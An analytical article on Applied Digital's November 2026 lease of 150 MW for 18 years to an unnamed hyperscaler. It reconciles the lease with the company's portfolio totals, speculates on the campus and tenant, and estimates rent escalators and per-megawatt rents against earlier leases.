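# Applied Digital's November 2026 lease of 150 MW to a hyperscaler: terms and economics

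## The company, its tenants and how a data center lease works

Applied Digital is a Nasdaq-listed data center developer based in Dallas. It secures land with access to a lot of electricity, builds data centers with power and cooling equipment, and leases them for fifteen years or more to companies that install their own computers for artificial intelligence (AI). Its customers are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale, such as the major cloud providers. On 23 November 2026, it announced another lease, of 150 megawatts (MW) for 18 years, to a hyperscaler it did not name. Faisal (2026) reported in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* that the lease is worth about $5.4 billion.

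The company dates from 2021 and began by hosting bitcoin miners, who need cheap power for the machines they run to earn new coins. It called itself Applied Blockchain until November 2022, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Applied Digital Corporation*. In its July 2026 results, Applied Digital (2026) still reported 286 MW of bitcoin hosting at two North Dakota sites, and its chief executive, Wes Cummins, called this the company's best business by return on assets. The miner pays for capacity, so the price of bitcoin does not affect the host as long as the mining continues. According to Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, the one remaining mining customer can cut back or leave at any time, subject to notice. Tenants under the AI leases also pay for capacity, but it is much harder for them to leave.

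For now, Applied Digital's business is building data centers more than renting them out. By the end of June 2026, it had leased 1,410 MW to AI tenants, and 175 MW of that was running, all at Polaris Forge 1, its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota.

### Who pays for what

The developer pays for the land, the building, and the electrical and cooling plant. The tenant pays for the chips, which usually cost far more than the building, and bears the loss if a new generation makes them obsolete. Applied Digital has some exposure to the business of owning chips through ChronoScale, a listed cloud company of which it owns about 96%. ChronoScale rents space in other firms' data centers and sells customers access to its own computing equipment. Applied Digital separated it from the leasing business in May 2026.

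The developer buys the electricity, and the tenant reimburses it for that and most other running costs. Applied Digital reports these reimbursements as tenant recoveries. In the year to May 2026, it booked $14.9 million of recoveries as revenue and the same amount as expense, so it made neither a profit nor a loss on them.

Tenant fit-out is the work of buying and installing the customer's equipment inside the finished building. When Applied Digital does this work, the tenant reimburses the cost plus a markup. In the year to May 2026, fit-out brought in $270.6 million of revenue against $258.1 million of cost, a markup of just under 5%. Fit-out made up about 70% of the AI hosting segment's revenue that year, so the segment's total revenue is a poor guide to its rent. Base rent, which tenants pay for space and power capacity, was only $99.8 million, but unlike fit-out revenue it continues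 for the whole lease.

### The terms of a lease

In a hypothetical lease, a developer agrees to supply a tenant with 10 MW for five years, at a rent of $10 million in the first year, rising 3% a year. The tenant may extend for another five years. Rent reaches about $11.3 million in the fifth year, bringing the five-year total to $53.1 million. That total is the base-term contracted revenue, the figure the developer would lead with in a press release. If the tenant extends and the rent keeps rising at the same rate, the second five years bring in another $61.5 million, and the developer may add that the lease is worth up to $115 million.

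The 10 MW in the example is *critical IT load*, the electrical power available to the tenant's computers, excluding cooling and other building needs. Data center rent is based on power capacity rather than floor area, so the price per megawatt depends on whether one counts critical IT load or total utility power. At Polaris Forge 3, another of its campuses, Applied Digital (2026) described 300 MW of critical IT load supported by about 430 MW of utility power. When it announced the first leases at its Delta Forge 1 campus, Applied Digital (2026) put "430 MW" in the headline, though the tenant had leased 300 MW. Dividing the rent by 430 MW instead of 300 MW would understate the price per leased megawatt by about 30%.

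Cooling alone probably does not explain a gap that wide. The company projected a power usage effectiveness of 1.18 for Polaris Forge 2, according to the release Fierce Network reprinted as *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. This measure is the ratio of a site's total power use to the power its computers use, so a site with 200 MW of computers would draw about 236 MW. A grid connection has to cover the hour of highest demand in the year, plus some margin, which presumably accounts for much of the rest.

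The *base term* is the period the tenant has committed to, which is five years in the example and about fifteen in each lease Applied Digital signed before November 2026. A *renewal option* gives the tenant the right to extend after that. Most of the company's leases have three five-year options, while the one at Polaris Forge 2 has two. In July Applied Digital said its leases were worth about $36 billion over the base terms and about $86 billion if tenants exercise every option. The tenants owe the $36 billion if the company delivers the buildings, but they have not committed to the other $50 billion. Applied Digital warned investors in May that a customer who does not renew brings in no further revenue.

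The 3% annual rise is an *escalator*, a fixed yearly percentage increase in rent. Applied Digital did not mention an escalator when it announced the leases at Polaris Forge 2, Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3. But the totals for Polaris Forge 3 suggest that rent rises, since the company expects $7.5 billion from the first 15 years and another $10.7 billion if the tenant stays 15 more.

Under a *take-or-pay* lease, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity. If the invented tenant ran only 6 MW of computers in its second year, it would still owe the full $10.3 million. If it left at the end of that year, it would owe the remaining $32.8 million. Applied Digital's leases are also non-cancellable, and a tenant that terminates simply because it wants to must pay the full remaining value of the contract. However, Applied Digital discloses in its risk factors that tenants may terminate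 under certain circumstances if construction runs significantly late, so the protection is much stronger once the building is finished.

The value of a fifteen-year lease also depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, which is why the announcements emphasize credit ratings. An *investment-grade* company is one that credit agencies consider to have a low risk of default, with a rating of BBB- or better from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's. Applied Digital calls its largest tenant "high investment-grade", but that term has no standard cut-off, and outsiders can't look up the rating without the tenant's name.

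CoreWeave, the tenant at Polaris Forge 1, is a cloud company that rents out AI computing. Applied Digital does not count it among its investment-grade tenants. In March 2026 CoreWeave moved part of its leases into a subsidiary and backed them with a parent guarantee that takes effect only if certain events occur. It also agreed to provide a $50 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not. The letter offers some protection, but $50 million is less than half of one percent of what CoreWeave is due to pay over the base terms.

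### Why the tenant comes first

AI data centers are too expensive and specialized for developers to want to build first and find a tenant afterward, as office developers sometimes do. Building a campus costs billions of dollars. Most of that money comes from outside the developer, and lenders want to see a signed lease from a tenant who can pay.

Two loans from Macquarie, an Australian financial group, show how directly Applied Digital's funding depends on signing leases. In September 2025 Macquarie lent it $50 million toward Polaris Forge 2. If Applied Digital had not signed a 200 MW lease by 31 October, the loan would have fallen due on 1 February 2026. If it did sign, it had 90 days to repay, presumably because a signed lease would bring in larger, more permanent funding. The company signed about ten days before the deadline and repaid the loan in November. In December 2025 Macquarie agreed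 to lend up to $100 million for new projects. That loan would run to December 2027 if the company signed a lease by 18 April 2026, and would otherwise fall due that July. The first lease at Delta Forge 1 came on 20 April, and Applied Digital repaid the loan in May, before either due date.

Applied Digital sometimes starts construction before it signs a lease. It broke ground at Polaris Forge 2 about two months before it had a tenant, and at Delta Forge 1 about three months before. It risks some early money on land, equipment and site work so that it can offer a delivery date, and delays most of the spending until the lease is signed.

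Tenants have their own reason to commit early. Applied Digital says it needs roughly 14 to 18 months to build a 150 MW data center and that sites with power are the scarce resource, so a hyperscaler that wants capacity in 2028 has to start looking before then.

### The leases before November 2026

Applied Digital signed its first AI leases of this kind in May 2025 and had filled five campuses a little over a year later. The figures below are approximate and come from the company's annual report.

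| Date signed | Campus | Tenant | Critical IT load | Base-term contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May and 28 August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 400 MW | $11.0 billion |
| October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | $5.0 billion |
| 20 and 22 April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | A second, "high" investment-grade hyperscaler | 300 MW | $7.5 billion |
| 20 May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | $7.5 billion |
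| 5 June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | 210 MW | $5.2 billion |
| **Total** | | | **1,410 MW** | **$36.2 billion** |

The annual report gives both 20 and 22 October as the date of the Polaris Forge 2 lease, and it includes Delta Forge 2 in a total dated 31 May 2026, five days before the company signed that lease. Neither discrepancy affects the sums. Adding the November lease gives $41.6 billion, which fits the total of more than $41 billion that Faisal reported, so that total can't include another large lease signed in between.

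The five campuses have three tenants. One hyperscaler leased the last three campuses, which total 810 MW and $20.2 billion, or 56% of contracted revenue. Applied Digital presents this as a customer choosing it three times, and it is fair evidence that the customer likes the product. But it also makes more than half of the expected rent depend on one company's willingness and ability to pay. The tenants' overall credit quality improved as these leases were added. Asianet Newsable reported that investment-grade hyperscalers accounted for about 65% of contracted revenue in May and about 70% after Delta Forge 2. CoreWeave accounts for the remaining 30%.

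### From contracted revenue to cash and profit

The $36.2 billion is the total rent that tenants will owe if Applied Digital delivers the buildings, and most of it is due many years from now. In the notes to its accounts, the company listed $35.8 billion of minimum payments, excluding reimbursed running costs. Of this, $451 million, a little over 1%, is due in the year to May 2027. The yearly amount then rises to about $2.3 billion as more buildings open. About three quarters of the total, $27.1 billion, is due after May 2031. Both totals count a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due next year, whereas lenders and investors would discount the later payments.

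Applied Digital reports rent revenue on a different schedule from its cash receipts. It records no rent until the tenant takes possession, then spreads the total minimum rent evenly over the lease. If the lease has an escalator, reported revenue exceeds cash rent in the early years. On the invented lease, Applied Digital would report $10.6 million every year, while the tenant would pay $10 million in the first year and $11.3 million in the fifth.

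Applied Digital earned $99.8 million of base rent in the year to May 2026 and paid $9.4 million of building costs that it could not pass on to tenants, including insurance and property tax. That left $90.4 million of net operating income, which is calculated before interest, depreciation and head-office costs. Keeping 91% of the rent at that stage is very good, but the company as a whole had a net loss of $250.3 million attributable to common shareholders.

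Most of that loss was not due to the leases. It included $220.1 million for staff share awards and a $59.7 million write-down of the cloud business, and only one AI building was earning rent. But the year's accounts also make the leasing business look more profitable by leaving out some interest. While a building is under construction, Applied Digital adds the interest on the related debt to the cost of the project instead of charging it against profit. It treated $39.6 million this way during the year. Once the building opens, interest counts as an expense that the rent has to cover.

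## What the November 2026 lease says and what it leaves out

An unnamed hyperscaler has leased 150 MW of critical IT load from Applied Digital for a base term of 18 years, at a total rent of about $5.4 billion. If the tenant uses every renewal option, the lease lasts 33 years and brings in about $12.7 billion. According to Faisal, Applied Digital expects to start delivering the capacity in the first half of 2028 if it meets development milestones, makes arrangements with utilities and obtains the necessary permits. Readers have to infer almost all the other terms.

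### Size, length and price

The capacity matches one standard Applied Digital building. On 27 November the company filed an investor presentation with the US securities regulator under a Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report news between their regular accounts. According to Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026), the presentation covers a standard 150 MW design with air and liquid cooling. The file name includes the date of the lease announcement, but the article mentions no terms of the new lease. This is weak evidence that the presentation omits them, because Basis Desk generates its articles with AI and this one misidentifies ChronoScale, the cloud company, as a blockchain business.

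Applied Digital's earlier leases had base terms of about 15 years, so this lease is its longest. If the term runs from delivery in 2028, it ends in 2046, and the last option ends in 2061. Base-term revenue averages $300 million a year. The 15 optional years would bring in another $7.3 billion, or about $487 million a year, so Applied Digital must be assuming rent rises over time.

The $12.7 billion total with options is the same as the one Applied Digital (2026) gave in its June release on Delta Forge 2, for 210 MW over 30 years. The match is probably a coincidence rather than a copying error, since the company's overall total with options has risen by about the amount this lease would add.

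Applied Digital's May lease at Polaris Forge 3 is bigger than the November lease in both capacity and revenue, so Scott (2026) was wrong in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ* to call the November lease the company's biggest ever. The May lease covers twice as much capacity and is worth $7.5 billion, or as much as $18.2 billion with options, according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus*. The November lease also covers fewer megawatts than the one at Delta Forge 2, but it is worth slightly more over its base term because it runs three years longer at a higher rent.

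*AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Applied Digital described the commercial terms, including price, as better than in its earlier contracts. The price claim is plausible, and Scott put the rent per megawatt about 20% above the company's earlier hyperscaler leases. The other improvements are less clear. The longer base term is presumably one of them, but a lease can also be better for the owner because the tenant has fewer ways to end it or bears more of the costs, and neither journalist mentions such a change.

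In October, Applied Digital expected to sign about 250 MW of expansion leases by the end of the year, with rents more than 15% higher and possibly longer terms, according to Quartr's *Applied Digital Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). If the 150 MW November lease counts toward that figure, the company had about 100 MW left to sign in the last five weeks of the year.

### The delivery date and its conditions

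Applied Digital has given a start date for delivery, but apparently not an end date. It usually gives both for its other campuses. For example, Quartr reported that the company expects to open the first capacity at Polaris Forge 3 in the second half of 2027 and the last in the second half of 2028. That campus is twice the size, so a 150 MW building may take less time to fill. Without an end date, nobody outside the company can tell when it will first collect a full year's rent.

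Applied Digital also gave a less precise start date than in earlier announcements, a window of six months. In May it expected operations at Polaris Forge 3 to begin in August 2027, and in June it expected those at Delta Forge 2 to begin in the first quarter of 2028.

The delivery window fits the company's usual building time of 14 to 18 months. If construction began at the announcement, it would finish between late January and late May 2028. If it takes 18 months, it would have to start by the end of December 2026 to finish by the end of June 2028. Applied Digital has a little more room than that, because it only expects delivery to begin by then and may hand over part of the building first.

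The three conditions are broad. Development milestones could mean anything from buying the land to finishing the electrical plant. Stenlund describes the utility arrangements as securing the electricity supply, which presumably includes a supply agreement and a grid connection. Regulatory approvals are the permits the project needs. Neither Stenlund nor Faisal reports which conditions Applied Digital has already met.

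In June the company attached no such conditions to the Delta Forge 2 date, apart from the general warnings at the end of the release. The November site may therefore have been less ready when the tenant signed, though the company's lawyers may just have wanted more careful wording.

Both journalists present these as conditions on the delivery date, but it matters more whether they are also conditions of the lease. If the tenant can end the lease because a utility refuses the supply, the $5.4 billion depends on events that neither party controls. A refusal would mainly delay the income if the tenant has to wait.

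### Checking the lease against the company's totals

A new lease should raise the company's portfolio totals by its own amount, so readers can check the announcement by adding the lease to the earlier totals. The table takes the $36.2 billion and 1,410 MW from the annual report and the other starting figures from the June release. The November totals come from Faisal and Stenlund.

| Measure | Before | November lease | Expected total | Reported total | Does it fit? |
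|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-term contracted revenue | $36.2 billion | $5.4 billion | $41.6 billion | Above $41 billion | Yes |
| Revenue with every option | $86 billion | $12.7 billion | $98.7 billion | Close to $100 billion | Yes |
| Investment-grade share of base-term revenue | About 70% | All of it | About 74% | About 75% | Yes, allowing for rounding |
| Critical IT load | 1,410 MW | 150 MW | 1,560 MW | More than 1.6 GW | No, at least 40 MW short |
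| Grid-connected power | 2.15 GW | Undisclosed | Unknown | 2.2 GW | Unclear |

The revenue figure with every option included, "close to $100 billion", only modestly supports the $12.7 billion value for the new lease, because it would also fit a value of $11 billion or $13 billion.

The gap in critical IT load is probably a rounding mistake. Someone may have rounded 1.56 GW up to 1.6 GW and then added "more than", as with the revenue. Applied Digital could also have signed a further 40 MW without announcing it. At the portfolio's average of about $26 million of base-term revenue per megawatt, that would add roughly $1 billion and bring the total to about $42.6 billion. The company would then have had good reason to advertise more than $42 billion.

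Grid-connected power rose by only about 50 MW, to 2.2 GW, which is harder to explain because the tenant's computers alone could draw 150 MW. Even if the total was rounded down from almost 2.25 GW, the increase would be only about 100 MW. In June Applied Digital had roughly 1.5 MW of utility power for every megawatt of critical IT load. At that ratio the new lease would need about 230 MW, bringing the total to nearly 2.4 GW.

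One explanation is that the new building will use power the company had already counted at an existing campus. That would make on-time delivery more likely, since the connection would already be in place or at least under contract. Another is that Applied Digital has not yet secured all of the extra power and so leaves it out of the total, which would fit with utility arrangements being one of the conditions. The two figures may also measure slightly different things, since the June release gave gross utility power, while Stenlund refers to peak power.

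### Which campus?

Scott places the new capacity at Polaris Forge 1 in North Dakota but gives no source for the location. The same article describes Polaris Forge 1 as a 400 MW campus with CoreWeave as its sole tenant. Faisal and Stenlund don't name a campus.

CoreWeave already leases all 400 MW at the campus. It started with 250 MW and added 150 MW in August 2025, which raised the value of its contract from $7 billion to $11 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The hyperscaler could therefore move in only if CoreWeave gave up space or Applied Digital expanded the campus.

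The portfolio totals are inconsistent with CoreWeave giving up space. If the hyperscaler had taken over the 150 MW that CoreWeave added for $4 billion, contracted revenue would have risen by only $1.4 billion, to $37.6 billion, and critical IT load would have stayed at 1,410 MW. CoreWeave would account for about 19% of contracted revenue, but Scott puts its share at roughly a quarter.

An enlargement of Polaris Forge 1 is possible, but Scott does not mention one, and the location may be a mistake. Faisal's article has a similar problem. It describes Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 as the campuses behind the new lease, but the loans Applied Digital is still arranging for those campuses are for buildings it had already leased out between April and June, under separate contracts.

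Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota, is at least as good a candidate for the site. Applied Digital has leased 200 MW there and says the campus could grow to 1 GW. Fierce Network reported that the existing tenant has a first right of refusal on the other 800 MW, so Applied Digital must offer the tenant that space before leasing it to anyone else. If the November lease is at Polaris Forge 2, the tenant has either expanded or turned the space down.

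A new campus seems less likely than an existing one. In June the company put "a Fifth Campus" in the headline of its release, and it would presumably have publicized a sixth as prominently. The October forecast was also for *expansion* leases. The small rise in grid-connected power fits an existing site better than a new one, unless the company has left unsecured power out of the total. This evidence doesn't show which existing campus is most likely.

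Applied Digital has been vague about the location for the November lease and hasn't named the campus, so investors can't yet follow the project's progress. The company also gave Delta Forge 2's location only as "a new southern state", but it named that campus, which let investors follow it in later updates.

### Who is the tenant?

Faisal reports that Applied Digital described the tenant only as a "tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler. "Tier-one" has no standard cut-off, and neither does "high investment-grade", the company's phrase for the tenant at Delta Forge 1. The description does exclude CoreWeave, as does the rise in the investment-grade share to about 75%.

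That leaves the tenant at Polaris Forge 2, the tenant that leased the three most recent campuses, or a new customer. Neither Faisal nor Stenlund reports whether the company has dealt with this tenant before. Applied Digital pointed out in both May and June that the hyperscaler was a returning customer, and it would have had even more reason to mention a fourth lease with the same company. The lack of any such statement in the coverage makes a different tenant slightly more likely, but two short news articles may easily have left it out.

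The new tenant's identity affects how much Applied Digital depends on one company. Before November, the tenant of the three most recent campuses accounted for 56% of contracted revenue. That share rises to about 62% if the same company signed the new lease and falls to about 49% if another company did. Applied Digital can truthfully announce a higher investment-grade share in either case, so such an announcement would not show whether its dependence on that tenant had grown.

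### What else is missing

In June Applied Digital called the Delta Forge 2 lease take-or-pay in both the text and the highlights of its release. Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) applies the term to all three leases with that tenant. Faisal, Stenlund and Scott do not use it for the November lease, and Scott uses it only for CoreWeave's. The new lease is probably take-or-pay as well, because dropping that protection would be a large concession to the tenant, and describing the result as better terms would be odd. This is an inference, though, and would need to be checked against the company's own documents before anyone relies on it.

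Several other gaps limit what anyone can calculate:

- Applied Digital has given no rent for any single year and no escalator. The same $5.4 billion could come from a low rent that rises quickly or a higher one that rises slowly, and the owner would prefer the second because more of the money arrives early.
- It has given no construction cost. It did give one for Polaris Forge 2 when it broke ground there, so an estimate may follow once it names the site.
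- The termination rights are unknown, including how late the building can be before the tenant may leave. The annual report warns of such rights in general but does not give the deadlines.
- Nor has it explained how the 15 years of extensions divide up. Three options of five years would match most of its earlier leases. A single option of 15 years would force the tenant to make one much larger decision in the 2040s.

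Some of this may appear in the company's accounts. Quartr lists its next quarterly results for 6 January 2027, and they will cover the period to the end of November, which includes the signing. The annual report contained a schedule of the minimum rent due in each of the next five years. If Applied Digital publishes a new schedule, subtracting the old payments from the new ones would give an estimate of the starting rent. The estimate would be reliable only if no other lease had changed in the meantime. Construction dates could move at any of the five campuses, so it would need checking against the notes.

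## How the rent compares with the June 2026 Delta Forge 2 lease

The Delta Forge 2 lease is the best comparison for the November lease because Applied Digital signed it less than six months earlier, also with an investment-grade hyperscaler, and expects both projects to start operating in the first half of 2028. The Delta Forge 2 terms in the table come from Applied Digital's June release. The two average rents are calculated from the announced totals.

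| | Delta Forge 2 (June) | November lease |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT load | 210 MW | 150 MW |
| Base term | 15 years | 18 years |
| Take-or-pay | Yes | Probably, but not reported |
| Base-term contracted revenue | $5.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Revenue with every option | $12.7 billion over 30 years | $12.7 billion over 33 years |
| Average rent per year, base term | $347 million | $300 million |
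| Average rent per megawatt-year, base term | $1.65 million | $2.00 million |

In its July results, Applied Digital changed the expected start at Delta Forge 2 from the first quarter of 2028, as announced in June, to the first half of that year. The change may reflect a delay of up to three months or just less precise wording. Either way, the two tenants should start paying rent at about the same time, so their rents can be compared without adjusting for inflation.

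The November tenant pays an average of 21% more rent per megawatt-year than the Delta Forge 2 tenant, calculated as contracted revenue divided by megawatts and by years. This measure adjusts for the projects' different sizes, but not fully for the leases' different lengths. If rent rises every year, the November lease's three extra years are its most expensive and raise its average.

For example, suppose two tenants each pay $1 million per megawatt in the first year, rising 3% a year. The annual rent would average $1.24 million per megawatt over a 15-year lease and $1.30 million over an 18-year lease. The longer lease looks almost 5% more expensive, although both tenants pay the same rent in each of the first 15 years.

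### Estimating the first year's rent

Applied Digital has disclosed no escalator for either lease, but it is possible to estimate both from the announced totals by assuming that rent keeps rising at the same yearly rate if the tenant extends. If rent starts at R and rises by a fraction g each year, the total over N years is:

R × [(1 + g)^N − 1] / g

Dividing the total with every option by the base-term total cancels out R and leaves g as the only unknown.

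At Delta Forge 2, the renewal options last as long as the 15-year base term. Rent in each renewal year is (1 + g)^15 times the rent 15 years earlier, where g is the annual rate of increase, so the totals for the two periods have the same ratio. The renewal years bring in $7.5 billion and the base term $5.2 billion, so (1 + g)^15 is about 1.44 and g is about 2.5%.

For the November lease, the equation is:

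[(1 + g)^33 − 1] / [(1 + g)^18 − 1] = 12.7 / 5.4 = 2.35

The escalator has to be found by trial and error. At 2.5% the ratio is 2.25, which is too low, and at 3.5% it is 2.46, which is too high. At 3% it is 2.35.

With these escalators, the first full year's rent comes to about $291 million at Delta Forge 2 and $231 million under the November lease. The next table gives the results per megawatt. The ranges assume that Applied Digital rounded each total to the nearest $100 million.

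| Estimate | Delta Forge 2 | November lease | Gap | Gap allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | 2.5% | 3.0% | | |
| Implied starting rent per MW | $1.38 million | $1.54 million | 11% | 6% to 16% |
| Average per MW-year, first 15 years | $1.65 million | $1.91 million | 15% | 13% to 18% |
| Average per MW-year, base term | $1.65 million | $2.00 million | 21% | 19% to 23% |

On these estimates, the November tenant pays about 11% more at the start. Its rent also rises faster, so the gap reaches 19% by the fifteenth year and averages 15% over the period both base terms cover. The rest of the 21% comes from the three extra years.

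### How reliable is the estimate?

The other leases give similar escalators. The totals for Polaris Forge 3 in *Applied Digital* (Chowdhry, 2026) imply an escalator of about 2.4%, close to the figure for Delta Forge 2, which has the same tenant. Across the whole portfolio before November, an escalator of 2.5% on every lease would have brought total revenue with all options to $85.9 billion, close to the roughly $86 billion the company reported.

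But these checks all rely on the assumption that rent rises at a steady rate through the renewals. A lease with smaller yearly increases and a jump in rent at the first renewal could produce the same totals. For example, the November lease could have a 2.5% escalator, like the others, and a one-time increase of about 8% when the tenant first extends. The starting rent would then be about $1.61 million per megawatt, 16% above Delta Forge 2's instead of 11%.

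The schedule of minimum payments in the annual report gives some reason to suspect such jumps. In the year to May 2031, when every campus should be open, tenants would owe a little under $2.2 billion if all 1,410 MW leased by June carried a 2.5% escalator, or $2.4 billion if rents were flat. The schedule rises to about $2.3 billion, which fits an average escalator of around 1%. Rents would then have to jump by roughly a quarter on renewal to reach $86 billion.

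The schedule combines all the leases, so it doesn't show which rents rise slowly. Perhaps CoreWeave's rent is nearly flat and the hyperscalers' rents rise by 2.5%, although that would explain only part of the difference. If both the June and November leases have 1% escalators, the gap in starting rent is about 19%.

The November tenant probably pays between 11% and 19% more per megawatt in the first year than the Delta Forge 2 tenant, before allowing for rounding. The 11% estimate assumes that rent escalates faster under the November lease than under the June one, and most other plausible assumptions give a bigger gap. Disclosure of either lease's escalator would narrow the range considerably.

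### Rents across the company's leases

Applied Digital's average rents were higher for CoreWeave than for the hyperscalers that followed, and they barely moved between October 2025 and June 2026.

| Signed | Campus and tenant | Average rent per megawatt-year, base term |
|---|---|---|
| May and August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1, CoreWeave | $1.83 million |
| October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2, investment-grade hyperscaler | $1.67 million |
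| April 2026 | Delta Forge 1, a second investment-grade hyperscaler | $1.67 million |
| May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3, same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | $1.67 million |
| June 2026 | Delta Forge 2, same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | $1.65 million |
| November 2026 | Campus and tenant undisclosed | $2.00 million |

The CoreWeave figure combines two deals. Based on the totals in Applied Digital's *APLD Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, rent averages $1.87 million per megawatt-year for the first 250 MW and $1.78 million for the 150 MW added later. The difference may only reflect rounding, since the company gave the totals to the nearest billion.

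Applied Digital's accounts provide a rough check on the CoreWeave average. In the three months to May 2026, the company reported $44.1 million of base rent from its first 100 MW building, which was fully open throughout. That is $1.76 million per megawatt-year, about 4% below the $1.83 million calculated from the announced total. Reported rent is already averaged over the lease, so it needs no adjustment for an escalator. Adding the running costs that CoreWeave reimburses would raise the figure to $2.02 million, about 10% above the $1.83 million. The announced total therefore seems to consist mainly or entirely of rent, and the same is probably true of the other leases.

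The November lease's rent is 20% above the $1.67 million that hyperscalers paid at the three campuses before Delta Forge 2, but only 9% above CoreWeave's. Over the first 15 years, using the 3% escalator, the premium over CoreWeave is about 4%. CoreWeave's buildings also open earlier, between 2025 and 2027, and a year or two of ordinary inflation would account for most of that premium. In real terms, the new tenant is paying about the same as CoreWeave, which has weaker credit.

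Applied Digital's management began describing the market as stronger before the rents in its own leases rose. On an earlier earnings call, Cummins said pricing was stable to slightly better and contract terms were more favorable, according to Barchart's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Applied Digital’s Q4 Earnings Call*. On the July 2026 call, management said rents had risen over the previous six months, but the three leases the company had signed in that period were at $1.65 million to $1.67 million, no more than the hyperscaler at Polaris Forge 2 had agreed to pay in October 2025.

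Mike Grondahl, an analyst at Northland Securities, asked why those three leases offered lower returns on building cost than competitors' leases. Cummins replied that the rents were in the middle to upper part of the range for direct leases of that size and length with such customers, but he has an interest in saying so and named no comparable leases. He also said that the talks on the three leases had been long, which suggests that the parties settled the price before the market rose. If Grondahl's premise is right, the June rent was low for its time, and part of the November increase closed an existing gap with the market.

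Brokers' surveys usually quote rents in dollars per kilowatt per month. In those units, the base-term average is about $138 for Delta Forge 2 and $167 for the November lease, and the implied starting rents are about $115 and $128. The starting rents are the better comparison with current asking rents, but many surveys cover leases of less than one megawatt, for which landlords tend to charge more per kilowatt.

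### Is this one of the expansions promised in July?

In July, Applied Digital was in advanced talks on two expansions with existing investment-grade customers. One was for about 100 MW at Polaris Forge 2, where the company had leased 200 MW of the 300 MW in the two buildings it had started. The other was for about 150 MW in a third building at one of the two Delta Forge campuses. Cummins expected the new leases to have "materially higher lease rates" than the customers' current ones, possibly longer terms, and otherwise similar conditions.

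The November lease fits the second expansion well, with the same capacity, a longer term, a higher rent and an investment-grade tenant. Neither expansion seems to have closed before the autumn, since Quartr still reported 1.41 GW of leased load in the results for the quarter to August.

At $1.65 million per megawatt-year, 250 MW would bring in $6.2 billion over 15 years, which also fits management's statement that the two expansions would add more than $6 billion at existing rents and lease lengths. The 150 MW building's share would be $3.7 billion. The November lease is worth $5.4 billion, or $1.7 billion more, mostly because it is longer. Using the 3% escalator, the three extra years add about $1.1 billion and higher rent in the first 15 years adds about $0.6 billion.

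If the match is right, the tenant is the hyperscaler that leased Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, and the building is in the South. News reports did not mention a returning customer, which is weak evidence against a repeat tenant, but the match is stronger evidence for one. The match would also make a take-or-pay lease more likely, because the tenant's existing leases are take-or-pay and Cummins expected similar conditions.

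The timing of new power supplies also suggests a southern site. Cummins said that Base Electron, a power producer about 10% owned by Applied Digital, would bring its first new generating capacity in the Dakotas online in 2029 and 2030. That is too late for a building due in the first half of 2028, though other power and transmission projects in the region may finish earlier.

The July plans may also explain why the critical IT load reported in November was at least 40 MW more than the total of the announced leases. Adding the 100 MW that Applied Digital was already building at Polaris Forge 2 but had not leased would bring the total to 1,660 MW. In July the finance chief, Saidal Mohmand, similarly said the company was building toward 1.5 GW when it had leased 1.41 GW.

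The match is not certain. Applied Digital was also marketing 1.7 GW of other capacity, and its standard building is 150 MW, so a new customer could have leased one. But Cummins described the expansion talks as advanced, and in October the company still expected to sign the expansion by the end of the year. The terms are also so similar that a separate 150 MW lease seems unlikely.

### Why would a tenant pay more?

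Landlords usually charge more to tenants with weaker credit, because they are more likely to stop paying. That may be why CoreWeave pays about 10% more than the hyperscalers that signed between October 2025 and June 2026. Weak credit can't explain the November rent, since that tenant is investment-grade. If the tenant is the same company that leased Delta Forge 2, its credit has probably changed little in the five months between the leases.

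A higher rent could also pay for more services. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* describes the company as combining site development, power, cooling and financing for its tenants. Delta Forge 2 includes waterless cooling and equipment for densely packed computers, so the June rent already covers these. The November tenant might have asked for more backup power or cooling, but there is no evidence that it did. Fit-out work is unlikely to explain the higher rent, because Applied Digital reports it separately from base rent.

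The site could raise or lower the rent. A third building can share the land, substation and power lines that the company paid for with the first two, so it should cost less to build. But the tenant may pay extra for a building next to its existing ones, because it is easier to run with the same staff and connect to the same computers, and there may be no other site nearby with power in 2028. Cummins also said that one southern site, which he did not name, would cost slightly more because of its soil.

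A general rise in rents most likely explains the gap. Management forecast higher prices for both new campuses and expansions, not just for one tenant or site. In October it put the increase on the expansion leases at more than 15%, close to the estimated 15% gap over the first 15 years. But most of the evidence for a wider rise still comes from Applied Digital itself, and the November lease is the only one it has announced at the higher price. The 100 MW at Polaris Forge 2 would be a useful second case because it has a different tenant and is in a different state. At the November average of $2.0 million per megawatt-year, it would bring in about $3.0 billion over 15 years or $3.6 billion over 18.

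## What the extension options to 33 years are worth

The tenant has committed to $5.4 billion of the $12.7 billion that Faisal reported for the full 33 years. The other $7.3 billion depends on whether the tenant stays after the base term ends in about 2046, and for how long, up to 2061. Applied Digital presumably can't refuse an extension if the tenant wants one and has complied with the lease.

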